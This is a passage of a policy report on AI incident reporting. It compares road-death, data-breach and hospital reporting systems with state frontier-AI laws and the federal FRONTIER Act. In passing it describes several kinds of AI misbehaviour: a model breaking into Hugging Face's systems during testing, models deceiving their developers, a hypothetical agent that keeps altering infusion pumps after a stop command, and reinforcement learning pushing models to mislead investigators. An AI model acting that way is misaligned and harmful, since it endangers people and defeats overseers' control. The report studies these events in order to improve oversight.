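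Companies must also report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must state how long it was stuck, in minutes, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Before this requirement, the motor vehicle department knew of such incidents only from news reports and social media. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many stops like these injure nobody, so a rule limited to injuries would miss them.

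### Road deaths

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and police in thousands of places record the crashes. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System, which NHTSA has run since 1975, combines these records into one national data set. It covers every known crash on a public road in which somebody dies within 30 days. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, reports a higher total because it also counts deaths up to a year after the crash and deaths on private property.

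Suppose a pickup truck hits a cyclist in Ohio, and the cyclist dies in hospital 12 days later. The crash enters the national data as follows:

1. A police officer fills in Ohio's own crash form. Other states use different forms with different wording.
2. An analyst employed by the state, but paid with federal money under an agreement with NHTSA, learns of the death from the police or from death records. The crash qualifies because the cyclist died within 30 days.
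3. The analyst gathers other records, such as the driver's licence history, the truck's registration, the ambulance times and the medical examiner's findings.
4. The analyst translates all this into standard codes. NHTSA trains the analysts, and every state uses the same coding manual. If Ohio's form has a box for a dark road with street lights, and an officer elsewhere describes the same thing in a sentence, both crashes get the same code.
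5. Software looks for gaps and contradictions, such as a death dated before the crash, and the analyst returns to the records to resolve them.
6. NHTSA combines the states' files and publishes them without names. It issues a final version later, after analysts have added late information.

The states could therefore keep their own police forms, because the federal government paid analysts to convert the reports to a common format. Researchers who study data breaches do similar work, but they can use only what companies and agencies have published, while the federally paid analysts can go back to the original records.

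The states also supply the data for the death rate's denominator, miles driven. State highway departments count traffic, and the Federal Highway Administration uses the counts to estimate the mileage. If State A had 1,000 deaths over 100 billion miles and State B had 400 over 25 billion, State A would have more deaths but a lower rate, at 1 per 100 million miles compared with State B's 1.6.

The system has gaps where states didn't collect information. States differ in how many drivers they test for alcohol, so NHTSA estimates the missing results statistically. Drug test results are harder to use because states test for different substances in different ways, and the agency warns against simple comparisons. The data also describe the circumstances of a crash but don't always establish its cause.

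Data on less serious crashes are much weaker than data on fatal ones, although the same police forces record both. NHTSA estimates national totals for less serious crashes from a sample of police reports, and it estimates that more than half of crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police. People can agree not to report minor damage, but a death leaves a body and leads to a death certificate and usually an investigation, whether or not the driver or carmaker is willing to report it.

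Road death data are the strongest evidence that state collection can work. Fifty states with different forms, budgets and police forces have produced comparable figures for half a century. The federal government has provided money and a manual but has not taken over police reporting.

### The four conditions, applied to AI

Road deaths are hard to hide, states record them in a common format, a national body is paid to compile the records, and there is a denominator for calculating rates. None of the other systems has all four of these advantages.

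| System | Event hard to hide | Common format | Paid national compiler | Denominator | What the data can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hospital reports | No | No | No | Rarely | Warn hospitals in one state |
| Patient Safety Act database | No | Yes, but often modified | Federal database, unpaid contributors | No | Show patterns among the reports received |
| California disengagement reports | No | Same rule, read differently | No; one state agency | Miles | Describe one company's testing |
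| Federal self-driving crash reports | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Only if volunteered | Help find defects |
| Road deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Miles | Compare states and years |
| State AI incident reports | Only the worst events | Mostly | No | No | Too early to know |

These cases show that some of the four conditions are not enough alone. Disengagement reports had a denominator but no consistent definition of the event being counted, and the Patient Safety Act had a common format that few organisations had any incentive to use. The cases can't prove that all four conditions are necessary, because only one system meets them all.

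For AI, the first condition holds only for some of the worst events. Nobody could overlook an attack that killed 50 people, but the attacker's use of a model might be visible only in the developer's logs. Death certificates have no entry for a chatbot's advice. When a model deceives its developer, there may be no witnesses outside the company. The state AI agencies depend mainly on developers to learn of incidents, whereas road-death analysts can learn of a crash without the carmaker's help.

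Even when an outsider sees the event, badly designed rules can leave the reporting to the company. California police can now issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, but they leave it in the car, and the company has to forward it to the motor vehicle department. The police don't have to send the department a copy. The AI laws have a similar weakness, since agencies don't have to review reports from victims.

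A common format is the condition that AI reporting comes closest to meeting. The three laws share definitions and core items, which puts them well ahead of the hospital systems. But no coding manual settles, for example, what counts as a loss of control or whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. An AI rule modelled on California's braking rule could leave less room for interpretation by requiring a report whenever a model under test connects to another organisation's computer without permission. Such a rule would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face without anyone having to judge how much the break-in raised catastrophic risk.

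No one compiles the state AI reports nationally. Doing so would take much less work than compiling data on road deaths, because so few companies report that one or two trained people could probably code everything. But someone would have to pay them and give them access to the reports. Neither a shared form nor permission for states to exchange reports would by itself provide both the money and the access, although later proposals rely on such channels.

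A denominator is harder to choose for AI. California could demand mileage because companies already measure it and a mile is a standard unit. AI developers also keep records of use, but the right unit depends on the danger. For break-ins during testing, it might be the number of test runs in which a model could reach the internet. For harmful advice, it might be the number of conversations on a subject such as medicine or weapons. New York's office might be able to ask for such figures in the rules it has yet to write, but only alongside an incident report, so it would still lack figures from developers that reported nothing.

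## Federal attempts to replace state laws, 2005 to 2026

Members of Congress have tried since 2005 to replace the state breach notification laws with one national standard. Committees approved several bills and the House passed one, but none became law. Since 2025 Congress has debated a similar question about AI. The history of the breach bills suggests that state rules, once passed, tend to last, although the AI bills have some advantages that the breach bills lacked.

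### The breach bills

The first attempts followed a scandal at ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records. In February 2005 the company admitted that it had sold data to identity thieves posing as small businesses. ChoicePoint first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required notice. Attorneys general elsewhere demanded notice for their own residents, and the company then notified about 110,000 more people. Other states hurried to copy California's law, and Congress began work on a national one.

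Two House committees produced rival data breach bills in 2006. The Energy and Commerce Committee's bill, H.R. 4127, would not have required a company to give notice of a breach if it found no reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or other unlawful conduct. The Financial Services Committee's bill would have required notice in fewer cases. Both bills would have overridden state breach laws, but the full House never voted on either.

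The House passed a successor to H.R. 4127 by voice vote in December 2009, but the Senate never took it up. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved a different bill, S. 1490. Under its harm test, a company that decided not to notify people would have had to send its risk assessment to the Secret Service, which could overrule the decision. This would have created a national record of the breaches that companies judged harmless, and hardly any state keeps such a record of its own.

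Later proposals were weaker in this respect. In 2015 Representatives Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch introduced H.R. 1770, which required notice only where there was a reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm. A 2018 draft by Representatives Blaine Luetkemeyer and Carolyn Maloney used a similar test but never became a bill.

| Proposal | When a company could stay silent | Effect on state breach laws | Where it stopped |
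|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4127 (2005–06) | No reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or other unlawful conduct | Override | Approved in committee; no House vote |
| H.R. 2221 (2009) | Same test | Override | Passed the House; no Senate vote |
| S. 1490 (2009) | No significant risk of harm, if the Secret Service did not object | Override, though states could add advice for victims | Approved in committee; no Senate vote |
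| H.R. 1770 (2015) | No reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm | Override | Approved in committee, 29–20; no House vote |
| Luetkemeyer–Maloney draft (2018) | No reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or economic loss | Override | Never introduced |

By 2022 Congress had largely stopped trying to replace state breach notification laws. That July the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a general privacy bill that would have overridden many state privacy laws but expressly left breach notification laws alone. It never reached the House floor either.

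### Why the deadlock lasted

Retailers, banks and technology companies wanted a federal law that replaced state laws, because one that only set a minimum standard would have given them another law to follow without removing any. State attorneys general and consumer groups would accept only a minimum that states could exceed. More than 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress in 2005 asking it not to override stronger state laws, and 47 repeated the request in July 2015. They argued that overriding these laws would reduce consumers' existing protections, and that states could change their laws faster than Congress as new kinds of data became worth stealing.

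In March 2018, 32 attorneys general opposed the Luetkemeyer–Maloney draft, saying it would keep them from learning of breaches that affected fewer than 5,000 people.

A compromise became harder to reach as more states passed their own laws. Most states had no breach law in force at the end of 2005, so even a weak federal law would have given their residents new protections. By 2018 every state had a law, and a federal law that barred stricter state rules would have taken protections away from voters in the states that had them. Companies had also already paid lawyers to work out how to comply with the state laws, so a single standard would have saved them less than in 2005.

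Business groups also disagreed with each other. Banks already followed federal security rules and wanted Congress to impose similar ones on retailers, who objected. The House Financial Services Committee, which oversees banks, and the Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees many other industries, each wrote bills for the companies it knew best.

### Would a federal law have produced more information?

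Some of these bills would have given regulators much less information. H.R. 1770 would have required companies to notify federal agencies only of breaches affecting more than 10,000 people, and would have ended their duty to notify state attorneys general. Most of the breaches that Edwards and colleagues studied were below that threshold.

Under state law, the retailer in the earlier example, which lost the Social Security numbers of 4,500 people across five states, has to report to agencies in four states. Under H.R. 1770, it would have written to all 4,500 customers but would not have had to tell any agency. Attorneys general would have had no letter to post, so the public would have been less likely to hear of the theft.

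A stronger federal law could have done better than the states. If Congress had adopted California's law nationwide in 2005, Alabamians would have had a right to breach notices 13 years earlier than they did. One national form could also have collected the total number of victims. The federal health-breach portal suggests that this was realistic. Under a 2009 law, healthcare organisations must report breaches affecting 500 or more people to the health department within 60 days, and the department publishes the reports. They report smaller breaches once a year. The department at first let organisations withhold notice if they saw no significant risk of harm, but since 2013 it has required notice unless they show a low probability that the data was compromised.

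The attorneys general were therefore right about the 2015 and 2018 bills, but it does not follow that state laws always yield more information than a federal one. How much information a law yields depends on its reporting threshold, who judges harm and whether anyone publishes the reports.

### One federal government, dozens of reporting rules

Even when federal law requires reporting, reports of a single incident can be spread across several agencies. Congress and federal agencies have written separate rules for different industries, and these apply alongside state law unless a state exempts the company. Suppose hackers steal unencrypted patient records from a publicly traded hospital chain, and 50,000 of the affected patients live in Texas. The chain has 60 days to report to the federal health department and 30 days to report to the Texas attorney general. If it decides that the attack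 is material to investors, it must also disclose the attack within four business days of that decision, under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule. A bank would have to notify its federal regulator of a serious disruption within 36 hours.

These rules serve different purposes because investors need to know whether an attack will cost the company money, while patients need to know whether someone has obtained their records. A count of attacks based on the investor filings will therefore differ from one based on the health portal, even though both sources are federal.

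In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. Forty-five were in force, administered by 22 agencies, and the other seven were proposals. The department recommended a shared definition of a reportable incident, a model form and, if possible, a single place to file. People suggest much the same remedies for fifty state laws.

Congress had already tried to standardise cyber incident reporting with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Under the act, organisations in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare must report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. An organisation that already sends similar information to another federal agency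 can avoid reporting twice only if the two agencies have agreed to share it.

The duty to report does not start until CISA issues a final rule. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 that would have covered an estimated 316,000 organisations, many of which complained that it was too broad. CISA missed the act's October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. Even on that schedule, more than four years would pass between the law's passage and the first compulsory report. A federal AI law that left important definitions to a new office could be similarly slow, whereas California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

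### From moratorium to federal standard

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, as part of a large budget bill. It was the first serious attempt to override state AI laws, and it included no federal rules to replace them. Negotiators cut the moratorium to five years, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The moratorium covered laws that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, so it would probably have blocked SB 53, which California had not yet passed.

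President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he threatened states with the loss of some federal funding and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge their AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. Dunne credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow legislation, but New York and Illinois went ahead with their frontier laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states could ignore it if they were willing to risk losing funding and being sued.

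The White House asked Congress to act in a framework dated March 20, 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* says the framework set out seven priorities, and describes a broader strategy of reducing fragmentation by overriding state regulation. Marsha Blackburn, by then a senator, had also drafted a national AI framework. She had sponsored the 2015 breach bill and the 2025 amendment that removed the AI moratorium, so she evidently objected less to overriding state laws than to doing so without a federal replacement.

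Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a replacement on June 4. Their draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office, in a document, described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish between federalizing those laws and overriding them. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

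As a compromise, the sponsors let state attorneys general choose to receive the non-public information that developers sent to the federal government, and let them enforce the federal rules in court. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called this "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", intended to keep the federal government from being a single point of failure. This addressed the 2018 complaint about losing information, but it did not let states demand more than the federal rules did.

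Within hours, Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, repeated the old objection, telling Roll Call that the draft made the current floor in state law a federal ceiling. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping effect on state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

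### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The House sent it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers fewer subjects than the draft did, and it would require better incident reports than any state does.

| | State laws | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needed to report stolen weights or loss of control | Death or injury | None | None |
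| Model deceives its developer | Report if it materially raises catastrophic risk | Not covered | Same as the states |
| Normal deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in two states | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State laws overridden | | Those regulating model development, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date |

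Removing the injury requirement closes the main gap that the summer's incidents exposed. The theft of a model's weights would have to be reported even if nobody was hurt, and so would the break-in at Hugging Face, provided that the models involved were above the computing threshold and the event counted as a loss of control. Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, cited the break-in as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement released by Representative Lori Trahan's office. The bill still doesn't define "loss of control", and the reports would be confidential, with only an anonymous yearly summary going to Congress and the president from 2028.

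The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, require extra information in incident reports, such as causes and the model's version, which no state yet requires. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports, so all fifty could read the same account in the same format, instead of three states receiving three versions.

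The daily fine could make staying silent about an incident more expensive than reporting it. In the earlier example, a developer with a 5 percent chance of being found out can expect to save money by staying silent unless the fine exceeds $20 million. A fine of $1 million a day could exceed that amount three weeks after the deadline. But courts could impose less than the maximum, and a developer that had never noticed the incident would not yet be late. The fines would also apply to every frontier developer, while the states fine only large ones.

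Another part of the bill could discourage reports. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and incident reports would go to an official in the same department. A developer might fear that a frank report would lead to the suspension of its most valuable product. In the example, a 10 percent chance of losing $100 million to a suspension would add $10 million to the expected cost of reporting.

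Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had at least protected employees from retaliation. State whistleblower laws might survive, because the bill blocks state rules on what developers must disclose, not on what their employees may disclose. But an employee in a state without such a law would have little protection.

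### How wide the ceiling is

The federal duty to report covers only frontier models, but the ban on state reporting rules covers any AI model. States could not require developers to report safety incidents involving models trained with less than 10^26 operations, and the federal government would not require it either. According to Anthropic, these models would include most of the Claude models released in 2026 and one of the models that entered other organisations' systems.

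The bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise the computing threshold, which would widen the gap. Developers have learned to train more capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss more of them over time, and only Congress could lower it. The restriction on the Under Secretary would make sense if developers instead needed ever more computing power to build dangerous models.

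The bill also leaves unclear whether it blocks existing state laws. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the subjects it covers. California could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 is not new. The sponsors clearly think otherwise, since the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. But judges would look first at the text of the law, and developers could litigate for years over which reports they had to file.

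If the sponsors are right, there might be a period with no reports. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive federal reports. CISA's experience with CIRCIA suggests that the setup could take much longer than that. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state duties in force until the federal system was running.

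Even so, the narrower clause won over some critics within seven weeks, faster than any breach bill had. The consumer group Public Knowledge backed the bill because it left states free to regulate child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted changes.

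In September, Senate negotiators were considering a different draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The House and Senate could therefore end up with incompatible bills, as they did on data breaches in 2009.

### Why AI might turn out differently

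As in 2005, the argument is over whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state laws, and some of the same institutions are involved. States are also legislating quickly again. Dunne counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and almost 150 new laws, though most are not about frontier models.

But a frontier AI law affects only a handful of developers, and some of them want one. On June 2, two days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint's central idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress turns recent and pending state laws into national ones. OpenAI has an interest in replacing several regulators with one. Still, it offered to accept duties much like those it already had, whereas the companies behind the breach bills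 usually wanted weaker rules than the strictest states had. Agreement is also easier because the three state laws are similar. CSIS found that the AI bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did, and it thought they could serve as a model for Congress.

National security is another reason for Congress to act. A stolen frontier model could help a foreign government or a terrorist group, whereas stolen customer data mostly harms the customers. Bullock writes that the Trump administration's attitude changed markedly in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking abilities. Officials who had dismissed such risks for months, and had mostly tried to override state safety laws, began to take the risks seriously. Federal agencies have classified information about these threats that no state office has. This is a good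 reason to send incident reports to the federal government, but a weaker reason to stop states from collecting them too.

The timing is also better, because only three states have frontier laws. A federal ceiling on those laws would take established protections away from far fewer voters than a federal ceiling on breach laws would have in 2018. If the breach laws are any guide, this advantage will shrink as more states pass their own frontier laws.

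### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result won't end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first, which is very unlikely. Trahan is preparing to try again, and on November 19 she released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Unlike Obernolte, she will be in the majority when the new Congress meets.

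Democratic control probably makes strong reporting duties more likely and a broad ceiling less likely. But a bill will still need President Trump's signature and usually 60 Senate votes, which will require some Republican support. The president wants to override state laws, and many Democrats have refused to do that unless the federal rules are at least as strong. The July bill would be stronger than state law on stolen weights and loss of control, but it would stop states from requiring reports about smaller models. Limiting the ceiling to models covered by the federal duty would remove that objection, though developers of smaller models would still face different rules in different states.

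If these talks fail, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets.

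## Ways to combine state AI reports without a federal statute

States can make their AI incident reports easier to combine without a federal statute. They could pass matching laws, share the reports they receive, or adopt a common reporting form. They have tried only matching laws so far, so support for the other two options comes from argument and from experience with similar schemes elsewhere.

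### Matching laws as a national standard

*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, which Congress could then build on. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants each law to require a public safety framework, reports of serious incidents and independent audits.

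States can copy each other's laws without permission, and three states have largely done so. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks these three have already created a de facto national standard.

Copying another state's law adds less than it seems to, however. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* argued that repeating SB 53 in New York would be largely redundant because California's law already bound the same developers. The main difference would be that a second attorney general could punish violations. Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint, that New York's law adds friction.

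Matching laws mainly improve one of the six tests of usable data, shared definitions. They do not improve coverage if every state copies the threshold that excluded the break-in at Hugging Face, and they could make that threshold harder to change. OpenAI asked California in August to widen SB 53, but if California did so alone, its counts would no longer match those of New York and Illinois.

California's extra category is a weak reason to wait, because every report has to state why the incident qualifies. An analyst could therefore exclude that category when comparing the three states. More generally, a state can widen its definition with little loss of comparability as long as its reports identify the additional cases.

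OpenAI's Lehane warns against "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws. The company has an obvious interest here, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* describes its state-by-state lobbying for the most favourable rules possible. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls on other states to go further than Illinois and set standards for what a safety framework must achieve. It predicts that either a patchwork or a de facto standard would eventually push the federal government to pass a stronger law.

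### A shared channel for confidential reports

Even if the three laws matched, the other 47 states would receive no reports. Narayan proposes that New York send them copies through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York General Business Law's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows this sharing and also lets the state's AI office pass on developers' summaries of risks from internal use. Narayan stresses that developers sometimes run their internal models with fewer safeguards than their public products have.

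One existing platform of this kind is the NMLS, a licensing system that state financial regulators share. According to CSBS's *NMLS At 15 Years*, the states built it as a voluntary system and launched it in January 2008, months before Congress passed a law requiring them to take part. NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing* describes one confidential report that companies file. All state regulators can read it, while the public sees only totals that do not reveal any company's data. Because the regulators all use the same filing, they have no duplicates to remove.

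The legal protection for NMLS data may not extend to AI reports. Under the U.S. Code, information in the system stays confidential when regulators share it and is generally protected from public records requests and private lawsuits. But the provision covers sharing among officials who oversee mortgages or financial services, and Section 22105.3 of the California Financial Code refers only to officials who oversee mortgages. New York's AI office might qualify under the federal provision because it belongs to the Department of Financial Services, but Cal OES, an emergency agency, almost certainly would not.

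States could still use similar software and rely on their own secrecy laws, but those laws differ. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public records law, but that law does not bind an agency in Ohio. Before sending a report, New York would need to check that the receiving state could keep it confidential.

Sharing would mainly improve access. It could also improve timeliness, because California could receive a copy of New York's 72-hour report 12 days before its own deadline. California might also learn of suspected incidents that developers did not have to report there. But New York would do most of the sharing, since California's and Illinois's laws allow a narrower set of recipients. Sharing also would not add detail to a vague report, however many states received it.

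### One form for every state

Road-death analysts translate fifty states' police forms into one set of codes. There are only a handful of AI developers, so it would be easier to start with one form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (OECD, 2025) provides a candidate. The OECD began with 88 questions, drawn partly from incident databases and a portal for product recalls, and cut them to 29, of which seven are mandatory. Governments can adapt the framework to their own laws.

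Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting* lists some questions that would fill gaps in the state reports, including whether several models interacted, what task the system was performing and how autonomously it was acting. A developer can also describe what it did to stop the harm or prevent a repeat.

The state laws list what a reporting form must include, so agencies can probably add voluntary questions. Only New York's office clearly can make extra questions compulsory. If New York did so, a developer could send the completed form to all three states instead of preparing a shorter one for the others. Companies did much the same with breach notices when they used California's headings in Maryland.

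A common form would make definitions more consistent and might improve causal detail, but it would leave other choices open. Wei and Heim list seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who reports, how serious an event must be and what happens after a report. If adoption is voluntary, states could also modify the form or not use it, as many organisations did with the voluntary Common Formats for hospital harm.

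### Copies of European reports

States could avoid some of this work by asking for reports that developers already write for the European Union. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a form that the Commission issued in November 2025 for the most capable models, with questions that follow the EU's code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers report which model was involved, the chain of events and the root cause, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, none of which the three state laws require.

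A European report could not replace a state one, because the state laws accept only federal rules as substitutes. New York's office could perhaps use its rule-making power to require a copy of the European report as an attachment, but only for events that New York's law already covers. So it could not have demanded OpenAI's European report on Hugging Face, the kind of report it most needs.

Copying would therefore add detail about causes without improving coverage, and it might lead developers to be less frank in the originals. According to act legal, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A developer's American lawyers may still worry that plaintiffs will try to obtain a copy, and may advise the company to write less in the European version.

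### One incident in two states

Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses an agent built on a frontier model to adjust infusion pumps. On March 3 a nurse orders the agent to stop, but the pump settings keep changing and two patients are injured. The developer learns of this on March 5, classifies the incident as a loss of control, and files a report in New York on March 8. By the time it files in California on March 20, it has learned that the fault began on February 28 and injured a third patient.

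The New York report could read: "On March 3, an AI agent kept operating after a stop command, and two people were injured." The California report could read: "On February 28, a model changed medical equipment without authorisation, injuring three people." Each could satisfy the law once the developer added why the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use. Officials who compared the reports could tell that the same company had filed both, but not whether they described one incident or two.

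| Field | Developer's answer | Use | Required by the state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number | A random number, repeated in every report of the event | Matches the two reports | No |
| Version of report | Update, March 20; replaces March 8 | Shows which facts are current | No |
| Date of incident | Began February 28 | Puts it in the right year | Yes |
| Date of discovery | March 5 | Shows whether the report was late | No |
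| Reason it qualifies | Loss of control that injured people | Allows comparison by category | Yes |
| Model and version | Named in full | Identifies other users at risk | No |
| People harmed | 3 | Allows comparison between thresholds | No |
| What failed | The stop command reached the main agent but not two helper agents it had started | Lets others look for the same flaw | No |
| Evidence | Activity logs, checked by an outside investigator | Shows how far to trust the explanation | No |
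| Repair | Stop commands now reach helper agents | Gives others a possible solution | No |
| Amount of use | 40,000 hospital shifts with this version | Provides a denominator | No |

The incident number alone would let New York and California recognise that they have reports of the same incident. If the number were randomly generated, the states could also print it in their anonymous yearly summaries, so outsiders could tell one incident reported three times from three separate incidents.

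Another developer needs different fields. The descriptions of the failure and the repair would let it check whether its own stop commands reach helper agents, without learning which company or hospital was involved. Neither description reveals a trade secret, but secrets would be harder to protect if the cause lay in how the reporting developer trained the model. The state could then withhold the full explanation and share only a test for the flaw.

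The developer could still write "unexpected model behaviour" in the field for what failed, just as hospitals write "Hacking/IT Incident". Somebody has to investigate the incident to find its cause.

### Investigations, evidence and near misses

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. Zaheed Kara's September GovAI brief makes seven recommendations that would address this and other gaps. States would need new legislation to make most of them compulsory, but agencies could start on some now.

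| GovAI's recommendation | Main test it would improve | What states could probably do under current law |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Coverage | Invite voluntary reports |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Coverage | Invite reports of those that injure nobody |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | Causal detail | Ask the developer to agree to one |
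| Make it easier to identify which agent acted | Causal detail | Ask about it on the form |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Causal detail | Publish guidance on which logs to keep |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Coverage | Promise not to seek certain fines |
| Require repair plans, follow-up and shared lessons | Access | In New York, ask for repair plans through rules |

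In practice, preserving data comes before most of the other measures, because investigators cannot reconstruct an event from deleted logs. According to act legal, the European Commission believes developers need to track relevant information continuously, since it may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice an incident. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose, so reliable identification of agents would have helped.

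A safe harbour that an attorney general offered without new legislation might be too weak to persuade developers to report. In the earlier example, reporting cost a developer $2 million and silence had an expected cost of $1.05 million. Suppose $500,000 of the $2 million came from fines for other violations that the report might reveal. A promise not to seek those fines would cut the cost of reporting to $1.5 million, which is still more than the expected cost of silence. The remaining $1.5 million comes from lawyers and lawsuits, and an attorney general cannot remove those costs.

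People disagree about whether reports increase that legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer doubted that broad reporting would be very useful, preferred to focus on critical incidents, and said reports could lead to litigation. A representative of the Future Society, a policy group, replied that a company that learned from reports and made improvements would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. That evidence would help a company that made the improvements, but the cybersecurity lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed feared written recommendations precisely because clients often adopted only some of them.

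New York can publish lessons from incidents in its yearly report. Besides the anonymous incident data, the report may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, provided it does not expose trade secrets or endanger security. But the first report is due in January 2028, so a developer whose model has a flaw already reported elsewhere could wait more than a year for a warning.

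### Incidents outside frontier models

All of these proposals would still depend on frontier model developers to report. Matias and Zhang argue in an October memo on New York's law that this leaves out much of the danger from AI agents. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and where people deploy it, rather than by the computing power used to train the model. By early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools.

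When a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer cannot see what happens. If an agent running on the model damages a customer's records, only the company or the customer may know. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of deployment.

Requiring thousands of businesses to report would improve coverage more than any of the other proposals, but it would lose the main practical advantage of the frontier laws, which cover so few companies that an official can telephone each one. All of those businesses would need to know the rules, and agencies would face many of the problems that breach notices have. Matias and Zhang suggest making reports easier to file and setting standards for both the reports and the analysis that follows an incident. A voluntary form for businesses could test broader reporting before any state makes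 it mandatory.

They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, can encourage models to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in analysed much of their evidence using a model that had taken part in the break-in. A report should disclose when an explanation depends on that kind of analysis.

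### Who would read the reports

Lower thresholds would bring in more reports than a small office is used to. One estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event, so two harmful events a year could mean 600 more reports. If each took an official a day to read, the office would need nearly three full-time people just to read them. The actual number of reports may be much smaller. METR's study of four developers found 44 incidents, though it relied on what the companies chose to share.

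The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risk for years, and that the state will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Cal OES could, for example, first pick out reports of continuing danger, then those whose cause might affect other developers, and record the rest in a few standard fields. An official could do the last step in minutes, which would make a large number of near-miss reports easier to manage.

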